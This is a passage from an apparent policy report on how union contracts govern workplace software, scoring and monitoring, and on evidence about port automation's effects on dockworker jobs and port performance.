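The law already gives unions some access to the information they need to detect violations. In *Acme Industrial* (1967), a union noticed machinery leaving a plant and asked the company where it was going, to find out whether the company was breaking its contract. The Supreme Court held that the company had to answer. The union had to show only that the information would probably be relevant, without first proving a violation. The clerks could use the same rule to request scores for a grievance about weekend shifts.

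But a union has to know enough to ask. Acme's workers saw the machines go, while the insurer's clerks may never learn that a score exists. The list of programs therefore matters most, and the insurer should have to update it without being asked. The union also needs the insurer to keep the records past the deadline for filing a grievance, since a clerk who becomes suspicious after 60 days can't use a log that was deleted after 30.

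### Trade secrets and security

The insurer will object to opening its records, and some of its objections are reasonable. The vendor may regard its scoring method as a trade secret and forbid customers to disclose it. Clerks who know exactly what raises a score may learn to raise it without working any better. The logs may contain policyholders' medical details and other clerks' disciplinary history. Each additional account with access to a system also increases the risk that an intruder will steal a password.

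The closest precedent is *Detroit Edison* (1979), a Supreme Court case about aptitude tests. Detroit Edison rejected employees for skilled jobs because of their test results, and their union asked for the tests, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company feared that leaked questions would ruin the tests, but it was willing to let a psychologist chosen by the union examine them. The Court ruled that the company didn't have to give the tests directly to the union and could withhold individual scores unless the employees consented.

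The labour board took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Minnesota Mining* (1982), in which a union wanted to know which chemicals its members were handling. The board didn't accept secrecy as a complete defence, and told the parties to bargain over conditions that would give the union the information while protecting the company's secrets.

The insurer's clerks could therefore propose that an outside expert examine the software under a confidentiality agreement and report only the findings. The expert might not need the formula. They could, for example, test the program by submitting records for two invented clerks who are identical except that one has taken three days of sick leave. If that clerk scores worse, the software penalises sick leave. The test would not show how much weight a supervisor gives the score, so the union would still need the viewing records.

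Read-only accounts, like those of the ILA clerks, reduce the security risk because nobody can use them to alter data. The clerks' union could also accept records with names replaced by numbers for most purposes, and ask for a named record only with that clerk's consent. USMX and the ILA have a joint committee, with four people from each side, that limits access to data on hours and wages and protects its confidentiality. The insurer and the union could give a smaller committee the same job.

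A general exemption for security is riskier. ILA clerks may not see updates that relate to cyber security, and the contract doesn't provide for anyone outside management to check whether an update deserves that label. This may do little harm when the update is to a terminal's container software. But companies also sell office programs that record keystrokes and read messages as protection against data theft, and the same records can show who takes long breaks. The insurer's clerks should let it withhold the technical details of its defences, but have the outside expert confirm that a program described as security software isn't also being used to evaluate them.

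No log will capture every use of AI. A supervisor could paste six clerks' performance notes into a chatbot on a personal phone and ask which one to discipline. The insurer would have no record of this and might not know it had happened. The union's best protection is to require supervisors to state in every disciplinary notice which software they consulted, and to let an arbitrator cancel the discipline if the statement is false or the insurer failed to keep the required logs. A supervisor could still lie, but would have to do so in writing and would risk losing the case if a colleague or a phone record contradicted the statement.

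## Writing clauses for hiring, scheduling and monitoring systems

Even if records show that a hidden score shaped a weekend roster, an arbitrator can rule against the roster only if the contract says how the employer should have drawn it up. Pacific coast dockworkers have had such a rule since the 1930s, though it came from their hiring hall and was unrelated to machinery.

### How a hiring hall allocates work

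Before 1934, most American longshoremen got work through the shape-up. Men gathered near the pier each morning and a foreman picked the ones he wanted. Some foremen took bribes, many favoured friends, and a man who complained might not work again for weeks. Pacific coast longshoremen struck for 83 days in 1934, largely to end the practice. A board appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt then ordered employers to hire through halls that they ran and paid for jointly with the union, which chose the dispatcher.

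Registration determines who can use the hall. In each port, a committee from both sides keeps the list of registered workers, and neither side can add a name alone. Fully registered workers have first call on the jobs, then those with limited registration, then casual workers if any jobs remain.

To fill a shift, an employer orders a number of workers with particular skills, and the dispatcher decides who goes. Under the traditional rule, "low man out," the qualified person available who had worked the fewest hours went first. Suppose four longshoremen are available on Monday and Tuesday, and each day the hall has two eight-hour jobs to fill.

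| Worker | Hours before Monday | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 96 | 96 | 104 |
| Brown | 88 | 96 | 104 |
| Cruz | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Diaz | 91 | 99 | 99 |

Brown and Diaz work on Monday, then Adams and Brown on Tuesday. In two days the gap between the most and fewest hours falls from 16 to five, and nobody has to judge who deserves the work. If the dispatcher had sent Cruz on Monday, Brown could have proved the mistake from the list of hours, without showing that the dispatcher disliked him.

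A working version also has to break ties and count refused jobs against people, or a man who turned down work would stay at the front of the queue. Skilled jobs such as crane driving need separate lists. Steady men, who worked mostly for one company, bypassed the hiring hall, which is partly why the union fought over them in 1971. But the two sides negotiated these exceptions, so a longshoreman could still find out which rule applied to him.

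### Who got onto the list

Equal hours did not help people the hall kept off its list. Members often sponsored their sons and brothers for registration. The ILWU's Portland local admitted no Black members until 1964, and women in the Los Angeles harbour had to sue to get a settlement on hiring in the early 1980s. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, many ports had separate Black and white ILA locals, and a federal court ordered Baltimore's two to merge in the early 1970s.

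Joint control could also harm workers already on the list. In 1963 the ILWU and the PMA removed 82 men with limited registration from San Francisco's list, including Stan Weir, the critic of the 1960 agreement. The men sued, complaining that the two sides had judged their conduct by standards adopted after it occurred.

A union that helps an employer design a scoring system could then have a reason to defend the scores against its own members. Workers therefore need to be able to appeal their scores to someone who had no part in the design.

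### Why job guarantees don't help

The insurer with 60 claims clerks could honor its promises on jobs and pay by keeping all 60 jobs and paying for every guaranteed hour, and still give the same 20 people every weekend shift because software ranks them lowest.

Scoring can undermine a job guarantee, because most guarantees protect people from layoffs but not from dismissal for poor performance. If the insurer raises the minimum score and dismisses six clerks who fall short, it owes them no severance for jobs lost to technology, and their departures count as attrition. A union with a strong clause on replacement still needs to control how software affects discipline.

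### How common the clauses are

The broadest estimate comes from a survey of 1,634 union members that Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, ran with the polling company YouGov in January and February 2025. He published the results in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Members read a list of six employer duties concerning electronic monitoring and automated tracking tools, and ticked those in their contract.

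About 38 per cent of respondents ticked at least one provision, 42 per cent didn't know, and the remaining 20 per cent or so believed their contract had none. The employer's most common duty was to notify workers before introducing such tools (23 per cent), followed by explaining how it would use the data (18 per cent). Access to the data is the rarest provision in the article's summary, but in its detailed results the rarest is the right to correct data, at 12 per cent. Most people who reported any provision reported only one or two.

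These figures measure what members believe, and Hertel-Fernandez didn't check them against the contracts. If everyone who was unsure had a clause, the share would be 80 per cent. Some of the 38 per cent may have mistaken a company policy for a contract term. Results for individual industries are even less reliable, since only 23 respondents worked in financial services.

Among members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 per cent reported a provision, compared with 23 per cent for contracts from 2022, 31 per cent for 2023 and 36 per cent for 2024 or 2025. The high share for the oldest contracts is hard to explain, though older clauses on cameras or time clocks may account for some of it. The rise after 2022 coincided with growing interest in AI, but the survey can't establish that one caused the other.

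Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision, and so were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. This fits the link between leverage and contract terms, although Hertel-Fernandez does not claim that it is causal. Members with provisions on notice, explanation, access or correction were also more likely to feel that they had a say over technology at work. This was not true of provisions that limited data or gave members the right to dispute a decision. Perhaps people notice the right to dispute only when something has gone wrong.

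The main source for the wording of actual clauses is an inventory at the University of California, Berkeley. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 contracts and collected provisions from over 175 of them. The inventory covers workplace technology of every kind and was not designed to measure how common the clauses are, so its proportion of about a third can't be used to support the survey's similar figure of 38 per cent. Kresge doesn't offer the provisions as model language, but unions use them as a starting point, and AAUP's *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (2026) reprints some for university staff to adapt.

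### Notice at UPS and the University of California

The Teamsters' contract with UPS, the parcel company, runs from August 2023 to July 2028. It requires UPS to meet with the union at least 45 days before any proposed change in technology, according to a summary by the Teamsters (2023).

A newer example, Teamsters Local 2010's *Tentative Agreement CX Unit* (2026), covers clerical staff at the University of California and includes an article on workforce technology. Members have since ratified the contract. The University must give 30 days' notice before it introduces technology within the scope of bargaining. If the union asks, the two sides negotiate over the effects, and the University should hold the first meeting within 15 days "when practicable".

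If the union replies on the day it receives the notice, it may have only 15 days of talks before the system starts, compared with 120 under the dock contract. The University's article also doesn't require the University to wait for the talks to finish.

Another article weakens the union's position further. In it, both sides waive the right to demand bargaining during the contract over any subject, even one neither had contemplated when they signed. The technology article should still protect talks over effects, because it deals with them specifically. But the University could argue that the union has given up bargaining over the decision to adopt a system until the contract expires in June 2031. This contract illustrates why CUPE, the Canadian public employees' union, tells its locals in *Bargaining Strong Collective Agreements for the Digital Age* to review the whole agreement, since there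 is no single "AI clause".

Union lawyers have drafted a stricter version for airline workers. *Model Contract Language, Job Protection, and Reskilling* (Bonomo, Pitta and Pitta, 2026) would require notice at the earliest of several events, including a request for bids, the choice of a vendor and a decision to run a trial. A trial would end automatically and could not become a past practice. This is a negotiating position, and no airline has agreed to it.

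### The University's technology workers

The University's technology workers belong to a different union, University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE), and their contract is separate from the clerical one. In May 2026 some 2,100 programmers, analysts and instructional designers moved to join UPTE. In *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America*, Belasco (2026), an analyst at UCLA and a union officer, puts the enlarged group at 8,400 and writes that their contract provides "the ability to bargain over the deployment of AI".

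That ability probably comes from state labour law rather than a contract clause. UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California* lists the gains in the 2025–2028 contract. They include steps the University must take before layoffs and 30 days' notice of changes to remote or hybrid schedules, but nothing on AI.

The union had wanted more, and in its opening proposals UPTE (2024) asked for new rules to cover the replacement of a position by a machine or AI. By the following spring the talks were deadlocked, and none of the 37 open issues listed in the *Findings Report and Advisory Recommendations* (2025) from California's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) mentions AI by name. The neutral fact-finder declined to recommend UPTE's demand for 60 days' notice of every change to a job classification, because comparable contracts offered little support for it.

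A right to bargain has some value because the University can't refuse to talk. But if the University introduced a scheduling program and the talks failed, an arbitrator would have no AI clause to apply. Daily Bruin (2026) reported that in late May the state board was still reviewing which bargaining unit the new members belonged in.

### Limits on what the employer collects

The simplest way to keep data out of a disciplinary hearing is to stop the employer from collecting it. The UPS contract bans driver-facing cameras in the company's trucks. A driver can check compliance by looking at the dashboard, as a longshoreman can check for an operator in a crane's cab.

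Phones are harder to check because an app can record a location without any visible sign. The *CBA Research Memo* from NLRB Research, a website independent of the labour board, describes a sprinkler fitters' contract that restricts company apps capable of tracking workers' own phones. Because the restriction depends on what an app can do, a fitter doesn't have to prove that anyone looked at the location. The memo contrasts this with a contract that lets the union challenge a monitoring rule as unreasonable but gives it no say in where cameras go or how managers use the footage.

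Employers often need some of the data for another purpose. UPS has to know where its trucks are to tell customers when a parcel will arrive, so a ban on location tracking would be unrealistic. In such cases, the union has to limit how the employer uses the data.

### Who makes the decision on discipline

According to the Teamsters' summary, UPS may not issue discipline "based solely on technology". Earlier UPS contracts protected drivers only from discharge, not from lesser penalties, when tracking data was the only evidence, and they made an exception for dishonesty. A union should watch for that exception. If a driver records a 30-minute break and the truck's sensors suggest 40, a manager can call it a long break or a false record, and only the long break would have been protected under those contracts.

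The word "solely" also weakens a clause. If a supervisor receives an alert, watches the driver for five minutes and adds a note, there is now a second piece of evidence, so the discipline no longer rests on technology alone, even though it would never have happened without the alert.

Bonomo and colleagues propose tests for the human review. The reviewer should understand the work and the system, gain nothing by approving the alert, see the complete record (including evidence in the worker's favour), have the power to reject the alert, and be required to explain the decision. They call a manager who only clicks "approve" "a signature block, not a safeguard". An arbitrator could apply most of these tests by questioning the manager, so they are more useful than a bare promise to keep a human involved.

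The University's clerical contract also protects human judgement, in this case the employee's. Technology may assist with duties but "shall not be a substitute for an employee's exercise of professional judgment". A clerk could cite this clause if a supervisor punished her for overruling a program's suggestion, but it wouldn't stop the supervisor from using a program to rate her.

### Explanation, correction and appeal

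The same contract's older rules on background checks are a much better model. If the University decides that a background check rules out an employee who is the final candidate for promotion to a sensitive post, it must give the employee a free copy of the report and a written description of their right to challenge it before the decision becomes final. The employee then has ten days to respond.

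The rules also let the University check credit records only for certain posts, and a missing credit history can't count against anyone. Most checks can go back no more than seven years. The University must keep the results out of the personnel file and destroy most of them within a year of filling the post.

An AI assessment of a candidate for promotion is similar, in that it may contain mistakes and the candidate would not otherwise see it. The union could ask to add "or software assessment" to rules the University already follows. This would help employees seeking promotion but not outside applicants, over whom employers usually have no duty to bargain.

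When a monitoring system makes a mistake, every record of it has to be corrected. In a training exercise by Bonomo and colleagues, a camera system labels an airport driver's hard braking "high risk", and the airline suspends him for five days. He says another vehicle entered his lane. The airline has kept only a twelve-second clip and didn't interview a colleague who was nearby. Even if he wins back his five days' pay, the label may stay in the system and affect his future assignments, so the lawyers would also have an arbitrator order its removal.

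### Committees that can only talk

A joint committee at the University of California can discuss technology with the clerical union up to four times a year, but it cannot make decisions. The dock committee that controls registration can keep a name off the list by withholding agreement, so each side has a reason to listen to the other.

The *No AI Dockworker toolkit* (2025), from the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), points unions to stronger rights under Dutch law. A Dutch employer must ask its works council, an elected staff body, for advice before a major technological change. To introduce a system that can monitor attendance, behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's consent or a court's permission. American unions have to win such a veto in bargaining.

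Some employers want to give unions even less than a committee like the University's. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI language. The memo instead offers a forum for discussion and reserves the use of AI to Harvard's "sole discretion". A union that signed it would probably be worse off than with no AI clause, because Harvard could cite the "sole discretion" sentence as a clear waiver.

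### A clerk with a score of 80

Suppose the insurer's software scores each clerk's claims per hour as a percentage of the office average, which is three. It alerts a supervisor when anyone stays below 85 for three weeks. One clerk settles 84 claims in each 35-hour week, or 2.4 an hour, and scores 80. Her supervisor suspends her for three days, which costs her $630.

The software treats all claims alike. Say a simple claim takes 15 minutes and an injury claim takes 45. For most clerks, one claim in six involves an injury, so the average claim takes 20 minutes. This clerk is good with injury claims and receives twice the usual share. Her 56 simple claims take 14 hours and her 28 injury claims take 21, which adds up to exactly 35 hours, so she works as fast as everyone else.

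In the first case, the contract has a notice-only clause, which requires the insurer to tell the union about new software 60 days in advance and discuss it. Because the insurer did both, the arbitrator finds no breach, and the clause gives the union no further protection.

The clerk still has a defence, because most US union contracts require just cause for discipline. But her union has to work out what went wrong with the score and then request the records that show it. If the insurer argues over the request for months, or has kept only weekly totals, she may have little evidence beyond her own memory of a heavy caseload. If she wins, she gets her $630 and a clean file, but the arbitrator may doubt that the contract allows an order to change the software, which could flag her again the next month.

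Now suppose that the contract also contains these terms:

- Ten working days before it disciplines anyone over a score, the insurer gives the clerk and the union the score, the records behind it and the formula.
- A manager with the power to reject the score examines the records, hears the clerk and gives written reasons.
- Discipline that skips either step is void, and the insurer must correct a misleading score wherever it is stored.

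The union could spot the injury claims in an afternoon, and the case would probably end there. If the supervisor suspended her anyway, the arbitrator would have more to base a decision on.

| Can the arbitrator... | Notice only | Data access and human review |
|---|---|---|
| cancel the suspension for lack of just cause? | Yes, if the union can get the evidence | Yes, with the records already in hand |
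| cancel it because no manager examined the records? | Perhaps, as part of just cause | Yes |
| order the insurer to correct the score? | Doubtful | Yes |
| change the minimum score of 85? | No | No |

The last row is a serious gap. If the insurer raised the minimum to 95, a careful manager could follow every step and still suspend people for falling slightly below average. The University's clerical contract favours the employer on a similar question. An arbitrator may decide whether the University applied a work rule properly but has "no authority to newly fashion or to modify" it. Bonomo and colleagues would instead bar employers from using any score or benchmark as a performance standard until they have disclosed it, tested it and obtained the union's agreement.

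If the clerk really was slow, the fuller clause would instead help the insurer, which would come to the hearing with complete records and a manager who could explain the decision.

### The employers' case

Employers can point out that without software, decisions about who works often fall to a foreman with favourites, as they did in the shape-up. A formula at least treats two people with the same record in the same way, and it is easier to examine than a supervisor's judgment. Monitoring can also protect workers. An alert about hard braking may prevent a crash, and camera footage can clear a driver whom another motorist has blamed.

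In an OECD survey of six countries that Hertel-Fernandez cites, 90 per cent of US managers reported using algorithmic management tools, far more than in France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Spain. Managers across the survey often said the tools improved their decisions, though many also worried about unclear accountability or logic they couldn't follow.

The evidence of harm comes mostly from workers' own reports. In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, those under more intense monitoring were more likely to report anxiety, injuries and pressure to work faster than was safe. Dangerous or badly run workplaces may monitor people more, so the survey can't show how much of this harm the software causes.

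The two sides may disagree less about scheduling than they think. The employer gains mostly from forecasting how many people it needs and when, while workers complain mostly about who gets which shift. The insurer could let software predict that Saturday needs five clerks, then use a version of low man out to assign the five who have worked the fewest weekend shifts in the past twelve weeks, choosing the junior clerk in a tie. Anyone could check the result against a posted list.

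The insurer could no longer put its fastest people on its busiest days. If it needed someone who could handle injury claims, the contract could reserve one of the five places for a clerk from a separate list, as the halls do for crane drivers.

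## Measuring the effects on jobs and port performance

Even if an arbitrator strictly enforces a clause, it may not help workers much. Ideally, researchers would compare ports with limits on automation to ports without them, to see whether the limits protect jobs and how much they reduce performance. The two US coasts allow a rough comparison, because the ILWU accepted automation in 2008 and the ILA later won bans on some of it.

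### How the Pacific coast accepted automation

When the Pacific contract came up for renewal in 2002, terminals still recorded much of their cargo by hand. Employers wanted scanners and satellite tracking, and the union wanted its members to do any work these created. The talks broke down, and employers accused longshore workers of working slowly and locked them out. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019), the ports stayed shut for ten days. President Bush then obtained the first court order in 30 years under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that lets a president ask a court to suspend a stoppage that endangers the nation. The ports reopened, and the two sides bargained with federal mediators.

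The settlement that November let employers bring in bar code scanners, GPS trackers and cameras that read container numbers. In return, employers who used new technology for work covered by the longshore contract had to assign that work to longshoremen at the terminal, not to an office elsewhere. Members approved the contract by about 7,400 votes to 900.

Before the next negotiations, officials from both sides toured automated terminals in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and Virginia. The contract they signed in 2008 accepts "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" and acknowledges that these will displace longshore workers. In exchange, ILWU members got the maintenance and repair of present and future cargo-handling equipment, except at a list of named terminals. The union's leaders had concluded that they couldn't keep the machines out. James Spinosa, who led the 2002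 talks, later said, "Never, ever have we found ourselves able to stop technology." The PMA collected that remark to support its own case, but it is consistent with the contract the union signed.

Employers soon used the new right. The union asked for more operators on the automated stacking cranes at TraPac, a Los Angeles terminal, but the coast's arbitrator, John Kagel, refused in 2014, noting that the cranes ran by themselves at least 70 per cent of the time. Under a 1957 understanding, a concession to one PMA member is open to all of them, so the union could not easily treat TraPac as an exception.

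By 2019 the Los Angeles longshore local was looking for help outside the contract. APM Terminals planned to automate part of Pier 400, and the local appealed the construction permit to the city's harbor commissioners. The Pacific Maritime Association called this "an end-run" around the contract and pointed out that the ILWU had never challenged the right to automate in arbitration. The appeal did not stop automation permanently, and by May 2022 APM Terminals was testing it on a quarter of the site. The local could ask public officials to intervene because the terminal stands on public land, but workers at an insurer could not contest new software this way because installing it requires no permit.

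The present contract took more than a year to negotiate and runs to 2028. Its automation terms, as summarised in the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), leave the employers' right in place but add conditions:

- Terminals that introduce automated equipment must employ a minimum number of workers.
- Employers may not automate the fitting and removal of the devices that lock containers together, and remote crane operators must work at the terminal.
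- "Automation clerks" monitor automated equipment and deal with the containers it can't handle.
- If an arbitrator finds that automation has violated the ILWU's jurisdiction, the employer must stop automating until it has put the violation right.

For an employer halfway through a building project, the last condition is tougher than a fine. The union also won higher pay for the maintenance work it had secured in 2008. Under the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), a qualified mechanic earns 25 per cent more than the basic longshore rate, up from 20 per cent. It is less clear how many displaced drivers can get those jobs. One union representative told the UCLA researchers that the promise of mechanics' jobs was "empty", because employers had retrained so few people.

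### Two studies of the same terminals

Most of the evidence on how automation affected jobs at Pacific ports comes from two terminals, TraPac and the Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT). In 2022, while the union and the employers were negotiating, each side paid for a study of the two terminals.

Flaming and Burns wrote *Someone Else's Ocean* (2022) for Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group, with money from the ILWU. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry wrote *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022) for the PMA. Nacht is a public policy professor at Berkeley. Henry helped found a company that sells automated inventory systems to ports, according to AJOT's *Do automated LA and Long Beach container terminals generate more work*.

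| | Flaming and Burns | Nacht and Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | ILWU | PMA |
| Main measure | Hours of work per container | Total paid hours |
| Years studied after automation | 2020 and 2021 | 2021, against 2015 |
| Result | 572 full-time jobs lost a year | Hours up 31.5 per cent, against 13.9 per cent at conventional terminals |

Flaming and Burns also compared hours worked on the ships with hours on land. Work aboard ship is hard to automate, so it serves as a baseline. If a terminal's yard hours fall while its ship hours keep pace with the cargo, machines have probably taken over yard work. The UCLA Labor Center gives the full range of their estimates as 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4 to 4.8 per cent of the roughly 13,000 dockworkers at the two ports. Many of them work part-time, so the share of hours was probably higher. If a full-time job means 2,080 hours a year, 572 jobs come to about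 6 per cent of the 19.5 million hours dockworkers worked.

Nacht and Henry left mechanics and guards out of their count of hours. Leaving out mechanics probably weakens the employers' case, because automated terminals need more mechanics and the ILWU had taken the repair work as its compensation.

The employers' study supports much of the union's, although their results sound incompatible. Nacht and Henry report that container numbers at the two terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by 31.5 per cent, so hours per container must have fallen by at least 34 per cent. Burns told the German broadcaster DW that he estimated a fall of 37 to 52 per cent at LBCT, and that growth in shipping had masked it.

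The same is true of Nacht and Henry's claim that the automated terminals handled containers up to twice as fast. Their chart shows containers per hour of ILWU labour. If that figure doubles, each container needs half as much ILWU labour, which is what the union was complaining about.

### Whether the cargo would have come anyway

The studies disagree about where the extra containers came from. Flaming and Burns attribute most of the growth to cargo that shipping lines moved from conventional terminals in the same two ports. Nacht and Henry credit automation with letting the terminals handle more cargo on the same land. The terminals had also grown. Capital & Main reported that LBCT's site combines and enlarges two older ones, so some of the hours counted as new may have moved from those older sites.

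Suppose the two terminals handled 100 containers with 100 hours of work in 2015, and 200 containers with 131.5 hours in 2021. Without automation, each extra container that still came to Los Angeles or Long Beach would have taken an hour of work at the old rate, so the effect on dockworkers across both ports depends on how many of the extra 100 would have come.

| Extra containers that would have come anyway | Hours without automation | Hours with automation | Difference |
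|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 131.5 | +31.5 |
| 32 | 132 | 131.5 | About zero |
| 50 | 150 | 131.5 | -18.5 |
| All 100 | 200 | 131.5 | -68.5 |

So automation cut total work if more than about a third of the extra cargo would have come anyway, which is very likely. The PMA itself estimates that roughly half of Pacific coast cargo is "discretionary", meaning it is bound for distant places and could use another coast's ports. The other half serves the region and has few alternatives. If the extra cargo had the usual mix, dockworkers lost hours overall, even assuming all the discretionary cargo would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

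The weak point in this calculation is its use of 2021, a pandemic year when more than 100 ships at a time waited offshore. Conventional terminals may have had no room for some of the cargo that TraPac and LBCT took. This objection would carry much less weight in a normal year.

LAist reported that employers laid off no union dockworkers in 2020 or 2021. The 572 jobs are work that would otherwise have existed, not workers the terminals dismissed.

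A third study from 2022, by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, is sometimes cited for larger losses. It simulates ten years in which terminals automate 50 to 90 per cent of the jobs at risk, and ends with 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs than without automation. But the study assumes those percentages, so its results show how losses on the docks would spread through the local economy, not how large the losses are likely to be.

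### The federal review

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, to compare technology at US and foreign ports. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) covers the ten largest US container ports and ten large foreign ones. GAO searched for studies of automation's effects published since 2018, but found too few to draw broad conclusions. It also found no available data on the effects, so it relied on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other organisations.

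All ten US ports had some software or sensors to track and coordinate containers, such as automated gates. Nine of the ten foreign ports used automated equipment to move containers, but only four of the US ports did: Los Angeles, Long Beach, New York and New Jersey, and Virginia. Those four are split evenly between the coasts, which weakens any comparison between an "automated" Pacific and a "protected" Atlantic. The Atlantic contract's strictest bans also date only from the latest negotiations, too late to have affected the figures in any of these studies.

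The people GAO interviewed mostly agreed that gate systems had helped, but they disagreed about cranes and driverless vehicles. Two operators, one of them American, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. Others valued automated equipment because it stacked containers more densely.

### Speed, cost and safety

Much of the disagreement over productivity comes from dividing by different things.

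| Measure | Automated | Conventional | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers per acre (in twenty-foot units) | 510 | About 350 | Nacht and Henry |
| Crane moves per hour | 25 to 30 | 30 to 40 | Moody's, quoted by the UCLA Labor Center |
| Containers per hour of ILWU labour | Up to twice the conventional figure | | Nacht and Henry |

A terminal can use land and labour efficiently while its cranes keep ships waiting longer. The Pacific Maritime Association claimed more recently, in its annual report, that modern terminals are about 50 per cent more efficient, which is close to the difference in containers per acre. The figure comes from the employers and doesn't show whether ships leave sooner.

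*Why does the U.S. lag other nations so badly* (Schmidt, 2022) summarises the most quoted evidence on cost, a 2017 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Executives and other specialists expected automation to cut operating expenses by 25 to 55 per cent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 per cent. In practice, expenses fell by 15 to 35 per cent, and productivity also fell, by 7 to 15 per cent. Flaming and Burns cite McKinsey, among others, for their view that savings are "doubtful". That goes too far for operating expenses, which did fall, but it is doubtful whether the savings repay the investment.

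Operators told GAO that this could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be near the end of its life. One said that earning a return requires at least 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot units a year, more than most US ports handle. Public money also makes automation look more profitable than it is, because an operator may profit from a project that would have lost money if it had borne the whole cost. Nacht and Henry write that LBCT invested $1.4 billion, but the UCLA researchers attribute that sum to the Port of Long Beach and say the company bought the equipment separately. They also say that most of the $700 million at TraPac came from the port.

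The evidence on safety consists mostly of individual cases. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month but had none in the months after it adopted automated gantry cranes. Keeping people away from heavy machinery could plausibly explain the drop. But remote crane operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach reportedly find it hard to concentrate when the machine does most of the work and they step in only now and then. Auckland began automating its port in 2016 and gave up in 2022. Three dockworkers died there in the first four years, and the UCLA researchers blame pressure on the remaining workers to meet unrealistic targets. Deaths are too rare, and too much else was happening at the port, to treat these as a measured effect of automation.

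### Whether union limits explain US port rankings

US ports rank poorly internationally, and critics often blame unions for keeping technology out. The American Action Forum's *The U.S. Port Competition Problem* suggests that low funding or a lack of technology may be part of the reason, and notes that US ports are less automated than the foreign ports it compares them with.

The usual ranking of port performance is the World Bank's index, which relates the time ships spend in port to the number of containers moved (*The Container Port Performance Index 2020 to 2024*, 2025). Ports with more automation do not do better in it, and the results of ports under the same contract differ noticeably. If union limits on automation explained the results, more automated ports should do better and ports under the same contract should do about equally well.

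The Maritime Executive's *Asian Ports Top World Bank Rankings While Many Large Ports Rank Lower* lists Charleston, which has no automated cranes, at 53rd for 2023. Los Angeles and Long Beach, which have the most automated terminals in the country, ranked 375th and 373rd. gCaptain reported that Philadelphia was 26th and New York and New Jersey 139th in the 2024 ranking, although the same ILA contract covers both ports.

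gCaptain's *Only One U.S. Port Makes Global Top 50* reports that Los Angeles then rose from 359th for 2024 to 88th for 2025. The ILWU contract was the same in both years, and no terminal can automate that quickly. Changes in congestion or in the World Bank's method may account for the jump. Because the ranking can move by 271 places in a year, it is weak evidence of how a six-year contract affects port performance.

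Other differences between ports matter too:

- **Land.** Los Angeles and Long Beach have almost no room to expand. This is the best argument for automation there, because denser stacking adds capacity that the ports can't get by building outwards.
- **Rail.** One person told the UCLA researchers that the ports' 12 terminals all have rail tracks on the dock but that "none of them work together".
- **Opening hours.** Most of the world's ten busiest ports work around the clock. Dockworkers in Los Angeles and Long Beach can work an overnight shift, but terminals use it only when there is enough cargo. Some operators told GAO that longer hours wouldn't help, because truckers don't want to come at night and many warehouses are shut.
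- **Type of trade.** Singapore mostly moves containers from one ship to another. Los Angeles has to unload most of a very large ship at once and send the containers inland by truck or train, so a shortage of either can fill the terminal.

Union limits affect what operators buy. Most of the US ports and operators that GAO interviewed said labour was a factor in whether they automated, and a few had decided against automating partly because they expected resistance. That could account for some of the gap between American and Asian ports, but nobody has separated it from the other causes.

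Cargo has also shifted away from ports where the union accepted automation, contrary to the critics' theory. The Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Economic Importance of Trade and the Ports to Southern California* reports that Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 29.9 per cent of US container trade at their peak in 2006–07 and 22.9 per cent in 2022. Much of the lost share went to the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where the union was resisting automation. Shippers had other reasons to switch, including a wider Panama Canal, lower costs and fear of another labour dispute in the west, and these evidently mattered more to them than which union had accepted automation.

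### Dock employment and cargo since the 1950s

The Pacific coast's ILWU workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, then recovered to 16,055 by 2024. Nacht and Henry report that the number of registered workers has grown by 52 per cent since 2002, but they apply that figure to the whole coast in one passage and to Los Angeles and Long Beach in another.

Cargo grew far more. Keesling's figures imply that it rose from about 20 million tons in 1960 to 56 million in 1977, while hours of work fell by half. By 2019 the PMA's members were moving roughly a million tons a day, as much in three weeks as in all of 1960. The counts may treat bulk cargo differently, but no change in method could explain most of the increase.

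Figures for the Atlantic and Gulf coasts are rougher. About 60,000 longshoremen went on strike there in 1956 and about 45,000 in 2024, which suggests the workforce shrank by a quarter. Cargo also grew quickly. By the port authorities' counts, New York and New Jersey handled about 3 million twenty-foot units in 2000 and 8.7 million in 2024, while Savannah went from just under 1 million to about 5.6 million. On the West Coast, Los Angeles and Long Beach together went from 9.5 million to about 20 million.

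The figures can't show that the ILWU protected jobs better by accepting machines than the ILA did by resisting them. Most of the decline in jobs on both coasts came from the container, which both unions accepted under negotiated terms. The Pacific coast then received the boom in imports from Asia, which was unrelated to either union's contract.

### How much growing trade protected incomes

When automation cuts the hours per container by 34 per cent, a terminal must handle 52 per cent more containers to provide as much work as before. At 4 per cent growth a year, the rate that port planners in Los Angeles and Long Beach used before the pandemic, that increase takes about 11 years. TraPac and LBCT reached it much sooner because their share of the two ports' containers doubled, from about 9 per cent in 2013 to 18 per cent.

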